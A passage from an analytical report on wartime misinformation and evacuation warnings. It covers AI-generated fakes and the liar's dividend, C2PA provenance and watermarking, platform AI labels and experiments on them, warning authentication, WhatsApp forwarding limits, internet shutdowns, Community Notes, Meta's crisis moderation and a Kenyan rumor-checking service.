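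Iranians in June 2025 had also had little chance to learn how often the Israeli military acted on its warnings. People in Lebanon had seen for months what followed a warning, but in Tehran the war was a few days old.

The dismissal of true footage is much better documented. In 2018, researchers used the term "liar's dividend" to describe how people can deny true evidence more easily once the public knows that convincing fakes exist. After the Minab strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but investigators later confirmed it was real. Alimardani told the Reuters Institute that some critics relied on appearances alone, arguing for instance that the lighting was too good.

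Netanyahu's opponents also claimed that real footage was AI-generated. A trick of the light seemed to give him a sixth finger in a press conference video, and one post suggesting that he was dead had nearly five million views. He then posted a video of himself holding up both hands in a coffee shop, and people pointed out that his cup stayed full after he drank from it. Others accused the New York Times of publishing an AI-generated picture of a crowd in Tehran, but PolitiFact found that the picture was authentic.

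Some fabricated images depicted real events. An official Iranian account illustrated the deaths in Minab with an image of a child's bloodstained backpack, which AFP judged very likely AI-generated. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets as a picture of the Iranian government's killing of protesters in January. The killings were real, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that exposing the image as fake helped the government cast doubt on all the evidence of them.

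This kind of denial predates AI. In June 2025, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, people dismissed a genuine photograph of a body in the rubble of Tehran by claiming it came from Syria, which would have worked just as well 20 years ago. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that AI fakes slow investigators down but don't change how they work.

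It is unknown whether the liar's dividend has kept anyone from fleeing. It plausibly could, since a family that believes real videos of strikes on the next town are AI-generated will underestimate the danger to its own. But most of the people recorded calling real footage fake were commentators or users on public platforms, many of them outside the country, who did not have to decide whether to leave. Researchers would have to ask people who stayed what real footage they had seen and disbelieved, and no published survey from either Iran war seems to have done so.

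This suspicion can also harm people who have already fled. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online for food when users of the social network Bluesky noticed garbled English embroidered on his blanket and decided that he was AI-generated. He spent hours trying to convince them that he was real.

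## Tests of provenance marks, labels and authenticated warnings

Saeed Ismail had no quick way to prove that his pictures came from a camera. In 2021, six organizations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, set out to provide one through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Its standard lets a camera, an editing program or an AI tool attach a signed record, called a Content Credential, to a file.

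### How a signed record works

Suppose that a photographer in Beirut takes a picture of a damaged building with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera notes facts about the picture, such as the time and the type of device.
2. It passes the picture through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody has a practical way to make a second picture with the same one.
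3. It puts the number and the facts into a record, and signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an approved company vouches that the key belongs to a camera of that make.
5. An app on the reader's phone hashes the file it received, then checks the number and the signature.

If H is the hash function, h the number in the record and s the signature, the record is valid when:

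H(file received) = h and Verify(public key, record, s) = true

Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. An impostor therefore cannot forge a signature the way British operators copied the German disclaimer in 1945.

The certificate matters because anybody can create a pair of keys. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases trust in a record on the identity of the signer. C2PA (2025) keeps a trust list of certificate companies that meet its requirements and another list of services that supply trusted time stamps. Certificates expire, but the time stamp lets a reader confirm years later that the camera signed while its certificate was valid.

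A valid provenance record shows that nobody has changed the file since it was signed. It does not show that the picture is true, as C2PA acknowledges in its explainer, and a camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene. Signers can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon suspended the service that issued certificates to its cameras, after a photographer showed that one model would sign a picture it had not taken. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) that the specifications themselves fall short.

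People who film a strike may have good reasons not to publish when and where they did so. The C2PA standard does not require a file's provenance record to identify the person who made the file. Its explainer gives the example of a witness to police violence who sends signed footage to a human rights group, which then removes the information about the witness using editing software that supports the standard. The record can still be verified, which improves the chance that a court will admit the footage.

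### How an invisible watermark differs

A watermark such as Google's SynthID is a faint pattern that the AI tool adds to the pixels while generating an image. People cannot see the pattern, but a trained detector can recognize it later. Because the pattern is in the pixels and not in a separate record that can be removed, it can survive compression or a screenshot.

However, a watermark carries much less information. It can identify the company whose tool made a picture, but it doesn't record later editing. Finding no watermark proves very little, since the picture could come from a camera or from an AI tool that adds none. According to *AI Watermarking* (2026), only Google, Meta and Amazon had deployed invisible watermarks as of September 2025. A year later, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues also found SynthID in files from OpenAI and from Runway, which makes video generators (*Drowning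 in AI Slop*, 2026).

C2PA recommends combining signed records with watermarks, so that an app can use the watermark to find a stored copy of a lost record. But the two checks work independently and can disagree. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) showed that a file can have a valid signed record attributing it to a human while its pixels carry an AI watermark. An app that checked only the record would not alert the reader to the contradiction.

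### How the marks get lost

The version of OpenAI's video generator Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor a signed record when The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) appeared. Some websites offered to remove the visible watermark from ordinary Sora clips. People who run an open model on their own computer can usually leave the marks out.

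Companies also use different marks. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Meta's AI tool marked its pictures in an older metadata field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read.

Platforms then remove many of the marks that do exist. All eight platforms that The Washington Post tested removed the signed record from its Sora clip. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own uploads from four platforms in September 2026 and found most of the original marks gone, although SynthID and OpenAI's own mark survived. Only TikTok consistently added a new signed record when it labelled something as AI-made.

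Messaging apps are a bigger problem for warnings because families use them to forward maps. WhatsApp normally compresses photos and discards their metadata, so a signed evacuation map would arrive without its signature. None of the platform audits tested WhatsApp.

A screenshot also creates a new file without the original record. C2PA states that its design guards against tampering but not against someone removing the record. A missing record can therefore mean that a forger or an app removed it, or that the file never had one. In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust files without a record.

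AI marks cannot expose genuine footage from another time or place, which was the most common kind of false material in June 2025. A signed record of its date could have shown that the Tianjin video was old, but phones did not sign videos in 2015. Even when most cameras sign their footage, people will be able to remove the record before reposting an old clip.

### How often platforms label marked files

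Audits test the best case, in which the person who uploads an AI-made file does not try to hide its origin. Indicator ran an audit in 2025 and repeated it in 2026.

| Audit | Uploads | Platforms | Labelled as AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts | 5 | 169, or 33% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | 1 Sora video | 8 | By 1 platform |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos | 5 | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% of uploads on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
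| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files, 59 uploads | 4 | 36, or 61% |

Labelling seems to have improved. Instagram labelled 15 of Indicator's 105 images in March and 14 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded in September. The change is large, although the two audits used different AI tools and 17 files is a small sample. Gaps remained on other platforms in September. TikTok missed both OpenAI files and YouTube missed the OpenAI video, even though those files carried several kinds of mark, and X labelled 7 of the 17 files.

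Labels can also be hard to find. YouTube's label on the Sora clip appeared only in the description, which viewers had to open. In a larger sample of posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, 40% of Instagram's AI labels were visible only in the description.

Labelling was much less complete for material that other people had posted. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and three of them examined 400 of the posts. They identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or altered images and videos that could pass as genuine. Platforms had labelled 14 of these, or 33%. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 47%. The researchers counted a post only when they saw clear signs of fabrication, so they may also have missed the most convincing fakes. The sample included fabricated war footage. The median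 view count for the deepfakes, including some found by searching for AI-related words, was 160,000.

During the 2026 Iran war, X announced that it would stop sharing revenue for 90 days with creators who posted AI-made conflict videos without saying so. Brookings noted that enforcement depended on metadata, which people can remove, and on Community Notes, which rarely become public. No one seems to have published how many creators X penalized.

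New laws may improve coverage. On 2 August 2026, California and the European Union began requiring AI companies to make their output detectable, though the EU gave existing tools until 2 December. In August, Indicator and WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies and found none at seven of them. Only one of the detectors they found recognized every image from its own company's tool. Someone checking a suspicious picture would also have to guess which company's detector to try.

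### What labels do to belief

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with a misleading AI-generated image that had actually circulated. Some saw the post with a label and others without one. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

The labels reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If half of people would otherwise lean toward believing a claim, a reduction of 0.25 would lower that share to about 40%. The plain label "AI-generated" had a smaller effect in the first experiment, 0.14, and in both experiments it barely changed how likely people said they were to share or engage with the post. A label that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead people had a larger effect, 0.34.

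All of Wittenberg and colleagues' images were AI-made and misleading, so the experiments could not show how labels affect belief in true claims. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union, using posts that paired true and false claims with real photographs and AI-made images.

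| Post | Correct judgments when labels were in use |
|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | More |
| True claim, AI-made image | Fewer |
| False claim, real photograph | Fewer |
| True claim, real photograph | No clear change |

People treated the label as a judgment on the claim, although it described only the image. They doubted true claims with AI-made pictures and were more inclined to believe false claims with real photographs. The label was supposed to help, but people's ability to tell true claims from false ones fell slightly, from d′ = 0.47 to 0.41. For someone with no bias toward believing or doubting claims, that is equivalent to a fall from about 59% correct to 58%.

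Both errors matter in a war. The Tianjin video pairs a false claim with real footage. A genuine warning could carry an AI label if an army used a synthetic voice to deliver it in the residents' language, as Netanyahu's office did with his address to Iranians. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a British experiment with a representative sample, found that labelling text as AI-generated also makes people think it less accurate.

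Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured how labelling some images affects belief in unlabelled ones. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-made or altered images, and labelled three of the six for some users. Labelling an image lowered people's belief in the event it showed by about 0.27 standard deviations. Unlabelled images gained about a fifth as much credibility as the labelled ones lost.

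These figures give a rough idea of when labels do more harm than good. If platforms label a share p of the false items that people see, average belief in false items changes by:

−0.27p + 0.054(1 − p)

Labels would reduce average belief in false war footage only if they covered more than one sixth of it. Platforms labelled 33% of the deepfakes in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, which is above that threshold. But only about a fifth of the false items that fact-checkers examined in June 2025 were AI-made, so labelling a third of those would cover about 7% of all the false items. At that level, belief in false war footage would rise slightly, by about 0.03 standard deviations. This calculation assumes that labels increase belief in unlabelled footage by the same amount even when they are rare, but the increase would probably be smaller. Labels would also make true footage more believable,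 which may outweigh the added belief in false footage.

In three experiments reported in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed participants a deepfake of someone apparently confessing to a crime or moral lapse. Most still relied on the video when judging guilt, including people who had read a warning that it was fake and believed the warning. Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out that their framing of the task contributed to this result. If the effect is real, a parent who knows that a video of a burning street is fake may still feel that the street is dangerous.

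### What provenance displays do to belief

A label showing where a picture came from might avoid some of these problems, because it supports genuine pictures as well as exposing fakes. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues showed news previews to 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway (*C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*). People who saw provenance information found the images more credible and trusted the news source more.

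This is weak evidence that the displays help people judge what is true. All the pictures were genuine, most of the stories were about subjects such as finance, and the researchers filled in some provenance details themselves. Participants trusted these details without being able to verify them. A forger could get the same benefit by drawing an imitation badge on a picture, unless readers learned to rely only on badges displayed by their own app.

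In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), 595 people in the United States and Britain rated posts in an imitation Twitter feed, some of which had deceptive pictures, then rated them again with provenance information. The information often made people doubt deceptive posts, especially those that combined several images. But when the record was incomplete or invalid, some people stopped believing honest posts. Two of the researchers worked for Adobe, which promotes the provenance standard, so they had no reason to exaggerate this problem.

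In a bombarded city, pictures would normally have incomplete provenance records because residents compress, crop and forward them. People may already be very suspicious of pictures even when no provenance information is displayed. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed British adults a news article with a real agency photograph, and many thought the photograph was synthetic. Those who did rated the outlet about 10 percentage points lower, and labels did little to correct the mistake.

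The participants in these experiments were not in danger and were not asked whether they would leave home. They were in North America and Europe and usually looked at one post at a time, with no one around them raising the alarm.

### Authenticating the warning itself

Labels and signed records have to be attached to a file, but most of the hoax warnings in Lebanon were phone calls. A family would therefore need a way to confirm the warning itself. Governments use several such methods for their own alerts.

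Cell broadcast sends one message from a phone mast to every phone in range. It needs no phone numbers or internet connection, and it still works when calls overload the network. An ordinary caller cannot send a broadcast, so it is harder to imitate than a text message. Forgery is still possible because phones generally display a broadcast without verifying the sender. Researchers at the University of Colorado showed in 2019 that someone could forge American alerts over 4G. American agencies must sign their alerts electronically before phone companies will carry them, but the signature does not reach the phone.

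Official apps can check that an alert came from the right server, but only for people who have a smartphone, a connection and the real app. Hackers can also get into the system behind an app. In October 2023, shortly after the Hamas attack on Israel, security researchers reported that hackers had exploited a flaw in an unofficial rocket-alert app to send false alerts to its users.

Residents can also authenticate a warning by checking it against a known social media account. In Lebanon, they could compare a call with posts by the Israeli military's Arabic-language spokesman. But the military told AP that it also warned people by phone, text, radio and leaflet, and it did not offer one place to confirm all of those warnings. Kristine Beckerle of Amnesty International said the military's late-night alerts appeared on platforms that not everyone uses.

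Israel's Home Front Command could rule out phone calls because it controls all of its channels and residents generally trust it. Neither is true of an army warning the people it is bombing. The Israeli call to Ali al-Salim came from a number with a German country code, and such numbers change with each call, so a list of approved numbers would be useless. The Lebanese government could repeat an Israeli warning in its own alert, but it would first have to find out whether the warning was genuine.

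An enemy army could digitally sign its warnings. It could give its public key to a body that residents trust more, such as the Red Cross, which could publish a way to check any message. A recorded call could include a short code for residents to look up. A valid signature or code would prove that the army had sent the warning, but not that a strike would follow. No strike followed the warning for the Masnaa border crossing.

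An army would also have to want people to be able to tell which warnings are real. Signed warnings would give it evidence that it had warned civilians, but they would also record how late or vague its warnings were. Abi Najem, the Lebanese cybersecurity expert, told AP that the Israeli military benefits from the chaos because it helps drive people out. That is an accusation about motive, and the military's silence on how it places calls does not prove it.

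### When only some warnings carry a mark

A scheme that marks only some genuine warnings can make the unmarked ones less believable. Suppose, as in the earlier example of the family and the warning, that hoaxes come on 4% of quiet days, that no hoax carries a valid mark, and that some genuine warnings arrive without one.

| Share of genuine warnings without a mark | Chance that an unmarked warning is true | Best response to an unmarked warning | Total loss in 1,000 days |
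|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no scheme) | 29% | Leave | about 950 |
| 50% | 17% | Leave | about 950 |
| 25% | 9% | Stay | about 920 |
| 10% | 4% | Stay | about 700 |
| 0% | 0% | Stay | 560 |

Marking half of the genuine warnings does not help the family, because it still has to obey every hoax. When three-quarters are marked, the family can ignore any warning without a mark, but it is then at home for the four attacks that follow an unmarked warning. Nearly all of the benefit comes from marking the last quarter of genuine warnings.

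The result is different where hoaxes are so common that people ignore every warning. At a hoax rate of 20%, a family loses 2,000 without the scheme, and marking three-quarters of the genuine warnings would reduce that to about 920. On these numbers, an authentication scheme would help most where earlier hoaxes had done the most damage.

A network shutdown can leave people unable to check the marks on any warning. When Iran cut off most of its internet in June 2025, residents could not open an app, read the Israeli military's posts or submit a picture to an online detector. Cell broadcast would still have worked where the masts had power, but only the Iranian authorities and phone companies could have used it. A phone can check a signature offline if it already holds the sender's public key, so people would have to install the key before the war. Sirens, radio and leaflets also work without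 the internet, but people can imitate them.

### Tests in active wars

No published study appears to have tested whether a provenance mark, an AI label or an authenticated alert helps people in an active war reject a false warning. The evidence from wars concerns narrower questions.

The Ukrainian study of air-raid alerts comes closest to a test of authenticated warnings, because the government sent the alerts through its own app as well as by siren and social media. People responded quickly, which shows that an official channel can work during attacks. The study does not show that they responded because the alerts were authenticated, since the researchers could not separate the app's effect from that of the sirens and did not study forged alerts.

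A test of authentication would need forged and genuine alerts to reach the same people. Something like this happened in Israel in June 2025, when people who received the fake text about bomb shelters could compare it with several official channels. But nobody seems to have determined how many recipients believed or checked the text, or whether anyone stayed out of a shelter during the next attack because of it.

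## Trials of platform limits, shutdowns and local rumor checking

Authentication helps people judge warnings they have already received. Platforms, governments and aid groups have also tried to slow false messages, correct them in public, or send someone to check whether they are true. Researchers have mostly measured how far messages spread or what people believed, and only occasionally whether people acted differently.

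### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp began limiting forwards in July 2018, after the killings over kidnapping rumors in India. Users worldwide could forward a message to at most 20 chats at once, and users in India to only five, according to Fortune (2018). WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit to everyone in January 2019, according to an update to its original announcement (WhatsApp, 2018). In April 2020 it cut the limit to one chat for messages that people had already forwarded many times.

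The main independent test comes from de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* They collected messages from 6,470 public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, and used overlapping membership to map how a message could travel. They then simulated a rumor on that map. A person who receives the message is "exposed" and has some chance of becoming "infected", meaning they pass it on to as many groups as the limit allows.

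A forwarding limit may slow a message without stopping it. For example, suppose that groups have roughly 50 members each, as they did in the study, and that no one is in two of them. Suppose also that everyone who forwards the message sends it to as many groups as the limit allows, and that one recipient in 100 forwards it.

| Forwarding limit | People each forwarder reaches | New forwarders this creates |
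|---|---|---|
| 256 chats | 12,800 | 128 |
| 20 chats | 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 chats | 250 | 2.5 |
| 1 chat | 50 | 0.5 |

The message's spread keeps growing as long as each person who forwards it leads more than one other person to forward it, as in the epidemic model of the Great Fear. In this example, only the one-chat limit stops that growth. Even that limit would fail if one recipient in ten forwarded the message, which is plausible for an evacuation map.

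In simulations, de Freitas Melo and colleagues similarly found that forwarding limits could make a message take at least ten times as long to reach everyone, but that a very shareable one still spread. In one simulation that used the timing of real Indian posts, 60% of users received the message within 200 minutes under the five-chat limit. The Indian groups contained a lot of automated posting, so messages would probably spread more slowly in ordinary family chats.

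The simulation does not model whether people believe a message or leave home because of it. The real limit is also looser than the simulated one, since it applies to each act of forwarding and a determined user can forward the same message again. Limits also apply to true and false messages alike. The satellite picture that led people to empty buildings in Haret Hreik in 2024 spread through WhatsApp, and the strike it warned of did take place.

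WhatsApp's own figures are larger. The company said that its earlier limits had reduced forwarding by 25% worldwide (9to5Google, 2020). The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in 'viral message' forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports a 70% fall in highly forwarded messages within about two weeks of the one-chat rule. Both figures count forwards of every kind, including jokes and true warnings. They also omit text copied into a new message and screenshots, so some of the 70% may have kept spreading in those ways.

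The limits have not ended mob attacks in India, where a new wave over kidnapping rumors came in the summer of 2019, months after the five-chat limit became universal. There might have been more attacks without the limit, but police campaigns, arrests and television coverage changed over the same period, and nobody has separated their effects from the limit's.

During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from the Facebook feeds of randomly chosen users for three months. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about the news by the end. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. An election in a country at peace is a poor guide to how frightened people react to a warning, but losing true information would matter more in a war.

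### Internet shutdowns

Governments often justify cutting off the internet as a way to stop rumors and prevent mobs from organizing. The best evidence that this could work comes from Germany, where the economists Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that attacks on refugees rose with anti-refugee posts on Facebook, especially in towns where more people used Facebook. During internet and Facebook outages, the difference between towns largely disappeared. The outages were mostly technical faults, not responses to violence, so they serve as a natural experiment on violence. The finding may not carry over to conflict zones, because Germany had working police and newspapers throughout, and the outages did not cut anyone off from air-raid warnings.

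Evidence from wars and riots suggests the opposite. The political scientist Anita Gohdes compared daily records of killings by the Syrian government with nationwide network outages in the first years of the war. The government killed significantly more people around the outages, especially where its forces were fighting armed opponents. It most likely cut the network when it launched offensives, so the outages may not have caused the killing. Either way, civilians lost phone and internet service when they most needed to know where the fighting was.

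Jan Rydzak compared protests in Indian states in 2016 with and without internet shutdowns. Violent protest increased during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak argues that peaceful protest needs more coordination than a riot, so losing the internet favors rioters. But officials order shutdowns where they expect trouble, which may explain some of the increase, and the study's daily data cannot fully rule this out.

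A mobile data shutdown in the Indian state of Manipur came too late to stop a false report and also delayed news of a real assault. Ethnic violence broke out there on 3 May 2023 and eventually displaced about 60,000 people. According to Indian press reports, a photograph of a murdered woman from near Delhi circulated with the false claim that she was a local victim, and a mob assaulted women from the other community the next day. The state cut off mobile data that week and kept it off for most of the next seven months. A video of the assault became public only in July, and police made their first arrests in the case after that.

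Shutdowns also stop warnings and calls for help. When Gaza lost almost all phone and internet service on 27 October 2023, the Palestinian Red Crescent lost contact with its ambulance crews, and wounded people could not call an ambulance. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* cites a submission according to which blackouts in Iran in June 2025 left an information gap that AI-made fakes filled.

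In the earlier example of the family and the warning, a shutdown that blocked every message would leave the family at home for every attack, at a loss of 2,000. If the family instead received and obeyed every warning, it would lose about 950 at the 4% hoax rate and about 2,500 at the 20% rate. At the 20% rate, a shutdown would therefore help a family that still obeyed every warning, but it would change nothing for one that already ignored them.

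This calculation covers only the direct route. On the indirect route, the people in danger are the targets of a mob. A shutdown might help them by keeping the mob from organizing by phone, but it would also remove their own means of learning that the mob was coming. India's 2012 cap on text messages, a milder restriction, had no clear result.

### Crowd-written notes on X

X displays a Community Note under a post only if volunteers who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful.

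Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, made the most careful estimate of the effect. They followed 40,078 posts from the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. For each of these they built a comparison from posts that had a proposed note but never a visible one. They weighted the comparison posts so that together they matched the noted post's views, reposts, likes and replies up to the moment the note appeared. The estimated effect on post i is then:

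τᵢ = Yᵢ − Σ wⱼYⱼ

Y is the number of reposts 48 hours after the note appeared, and the weights w are summed over the comparison posts j. A small further correction adjusts for imperfect matches.

Notes cut reposts by 46.1% after they appeared. Over the whole life of a post, they cut reposts by only 11.6% and views by 5.5%, because most people had seen the post before the note appeared. Notes that appeared within 12 hours cut total reposts by 24.9%, while those that took 47 hours or more cut them by 0.1%. Views grew 13.6% faster after these late notes than they would have otherwise, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts that people had stopped looking at.

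Slaughter and colleagues needed at least an hour of history to build each comparison, so their estimate excludes notes that appeared in the first hour, when a family in Beirut would have had to decide whether to flee. The posts also covered ordinary controversies, not only wars. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes two other studies, both by one team, that disagree. One found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, while the other found no effect on engagement.

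In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 1.8 million notes and found that raters reached agreement on only 11.5% of them. Among posts that got a helpful note, the median wait was 15.3 hours. The average was 65.7 hours because some posts waited for days.

Checks during crises found many false posts without a Community Note. For the Israel-Hamas war, Bloomberg's *How Musk's X Is Failing To Stem the Surge of Misinformation* measured how long notes took to appear, while ProPublica looked for false posts that had none. ISD, a London research group, examined claims about two American hurricanes. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* covers the fighting of May 2025.

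| Check | Crisis | False or misleading posts | With a visible note | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Israel and Hamas, October 2023 | Nearly 400 | All (chosen for having one) | Typically more than 7 hours, up to 70 |
| ProPublica | Israel and Hamas, 2023 | 2,000 | About 20% | Hours |
| ISD | Hurricanes Helene and Milton, 2024 | A sample of widely seen claims | 10% | 46 hours on average |
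| Center for the Study of Organized Hate | India and Pakistan, May 2025 | 437 | 17% | Not given |

In a war, notes would remove roughly 2% of all reposts of misleading posts if 17% of those posts get a note and each note removes 11.6% of a post's reposts. The share could be higher if notes go to the most popular posts, or if X has become faster at adding notes since 2023, as the company says.

Notes do seem to change what people believe once they see them. Borenstein and colleagues cite an experiment in which people shown notes were better at recognizing misleading posts, and trusted the notes more than a bare warning flag. In another experiment, notes worked best against rumors of good news, while links to related news articles worked better against rumors of bad news, which include nearly all rumors that make people flee. Neither experiment measured whether notes or links affect decisions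 to leave home.

The clearest failure on the indirect route came during Britain's 2024 riots. Posts falsely claimed that the attacker who had killed three girls in Southport was a Muslim asylum seeker, and crowds attacked mosques and hotels housing asylum seekers. The think tank Demos concluded that notes had failed to contain the false claims and were largely invisible to users during the riots, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*.

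Brookings points out that a company can move its own staff to a crisis but cannot reassign volunteers, and found that the share of notes rated helpful had fallen as more of them mentioned AI. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, advised the company not to introduce its own Community Notes in countries in crisis or protracted conflict. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* explains that armed groups could organize supporters to rate propaganda as helpful, people without internet could not take part, and a misleading note about an ethnic group could lead to attacks on it. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June, Meta promised to consider these criteria and implement the advice in part, but did not commit to excluding countries at war.

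### Meta's emergency measures

Facebook's handling of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, from 2020 to 2022, is one of the longest tests of emergency moderation. Meta hired reviewers who spoke local languages and improved its automatic detection of hate speech. In November 2021 it said it had acted on more than 92,000 items for hate speech in six months, about 98% of which it had found before anyone reported them.

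The second figure is a share of the posts that Meta removed, so it doesn't measure how many Meta missed. According to a lawsuit in Kenya, the missed posts included some that named Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, and accused him of crimes. Amare's son reported them in October 2021. Gunmen killed the professor outside his home on 3 November, and the son says Facebook agreed about a week later to remove one post. The son has since sought asylum in the United States. A court has yet to decide whether the gunmen acted because of the posts.

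Removing an unconfirmed rumor can do harm too. In July 2021 a Facebook user wrote that Tigrayan forces had killed and raped civilians in Raya Kobo, in the neighboring Amhara region, with help from Tigrayan residents. The Oversight Board agreed that Meta should remove the post, because an unverified accusation against an ethnic group could incite killings during a war. Amnesty International later documented that Tigrayan fighters had killed civilians in Kobo that September. A resident who left because of the July post would have been safer, but the post might also have put Tigrayan residents in more danger.

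Meta said it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 items in Hebrew and Arabic in the three days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It had also lowered how certain its software had to be before acting. As a result, the software removed a genuine video of dead and injured people at al-Shifa hospital in Gaza. Meta restored the video after the Oversight Board took up the case. The Board acknowledged Meta's reason for lowering the threshold but found that the change had increased mistaken removals.

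Meta also has a standing plan for emergencies, the Crisis Policy Protocol, which has covered Israel since the October 2023 attack. On 15 June 2025, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-made video of ruined buildings and claimed that it showed Haifa live. Six users reported the video, and Meta's software sent it to fact-checkers, who never reviewed it. The video got more than 700,000 views. Meta told the Oversight Board that activating the protocol had not changed its automatic moderation of the conflict.

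In March 2026 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta should have given the video its "High Risk AI" label but did not have to remove it, because it was unlikely to cause imminent physical harm. Meta had reached the same view on harm without analyzing the risk, because none of its outside partners had flagged the post. A forged evacuation order would more clearly meet the test for removal, but under Meta's practice at the time, someone outside the company would still have had to report it first. The Board asked Meta to look for such material itself during a crisis.

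One ruling is too little evidence to judge how reliably the protocol works, and Meta has not published figures on its success rate. X's main emergency step in 2026 was to suspend payments to creators who post undisclosed AI war videos, but many people who post such videos are not in the payment program, according to Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy*.

### Paying people to stay off a platform

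Experiments that pay people to give up Facebook or WhatsApp can show how those platforms affect their users, because participants are assigned at random. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Americans $102 each to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Deactivation reduced their knowledge of the news by about 0.19 standard deviations and the polarization of their views on political issues by about 0.16 standard deviations.

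Nejla Asimovic and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina in July 2019, during the week when the country remembers the Srebrenica genocide. People who left Facebook thought worse of other ethnic groups than people who stayed, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The effect was clearest in ethnically uniform areas, where people had few chances to meet other groups offline. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to studying a divided society that has seen mass expulsion, though it covered only one week, 24 years after the war.

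In Brazil, Tiago Ventura and colleagues paid people to avoid pictures, videos and voice messages on WhatsApp for three weeks before the 2022 election. Participants remembered seeing fewer false rumors, but also less true news. Their ability to judge claims did not measurably change.

These experiments remove individuals from a platform that everyone else keeps using. The German outages, which cut off whole towns, show that the effect on a community can be different. Still, participants repeatedly missed true news as well, so people who hear fewer rumors may not understand their situation better.

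### Checking rumors on the ground

Una Hakika ("Are you sure?" in Swahili) was a rumor-checking service in Kenya's Tana Delta, where massacres between the Pokomo, mostly farmers, and the Orma, mostly herders, had taken place in the months before the March 2013 election. The Sentinel Project, which ran it, thought false rumors had added to the fear behind the killings. Residents reported rumors by text, phone, email or website. Staff consulted the police, the Red Cross and local volunteers, looked for several sources, and sent the answer to the people and villages concerned, usually by the same means.

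Silverman's *How Una Hakika helped slow the spread of dangerous rumors* reports that the service investigated more than 350 rumors in two years, recruited about 200 volunteers and signed up more than 1,500 subscribers. A survey at the end ranked it among the area's most trusted sources, behind only radio and television. Residents also said they came across fewer unconfirmed reports than before and checked more of them.

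The project produced these figures itself and had no comparison area. The worst violence had ended before the service began, and neither the surveys nor Silverman's account measures whether the service prevented further violence. The project's claim that each subscriber shared updates with 30 other people is also uncertain. The 1,500 subscribers made up one in 15 adult phone users, which implies about 22,500 users in all, but sharing at that rate would have reached 45,000 people if nobody received the same update twice. If the estimate is right, many people must have received the same update more than once.

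When a fisherman disappeared near the village of Nduru, a rumor that he had been murdered reached the Pokomo village of Ngao a day before it reached neighboring Kipao, an Orma village that heard it through another Orma village. Una Hakika could trace this path and knew which villages to contact. Three days after the first report, the man's body was found with machete wounds. To be honest with residents, Una Hakika had to confirm the rumor in a place where killings had led to massacres. Waiting three days for confirmation would also be far too slow if the rumor were about a threatened air strike.

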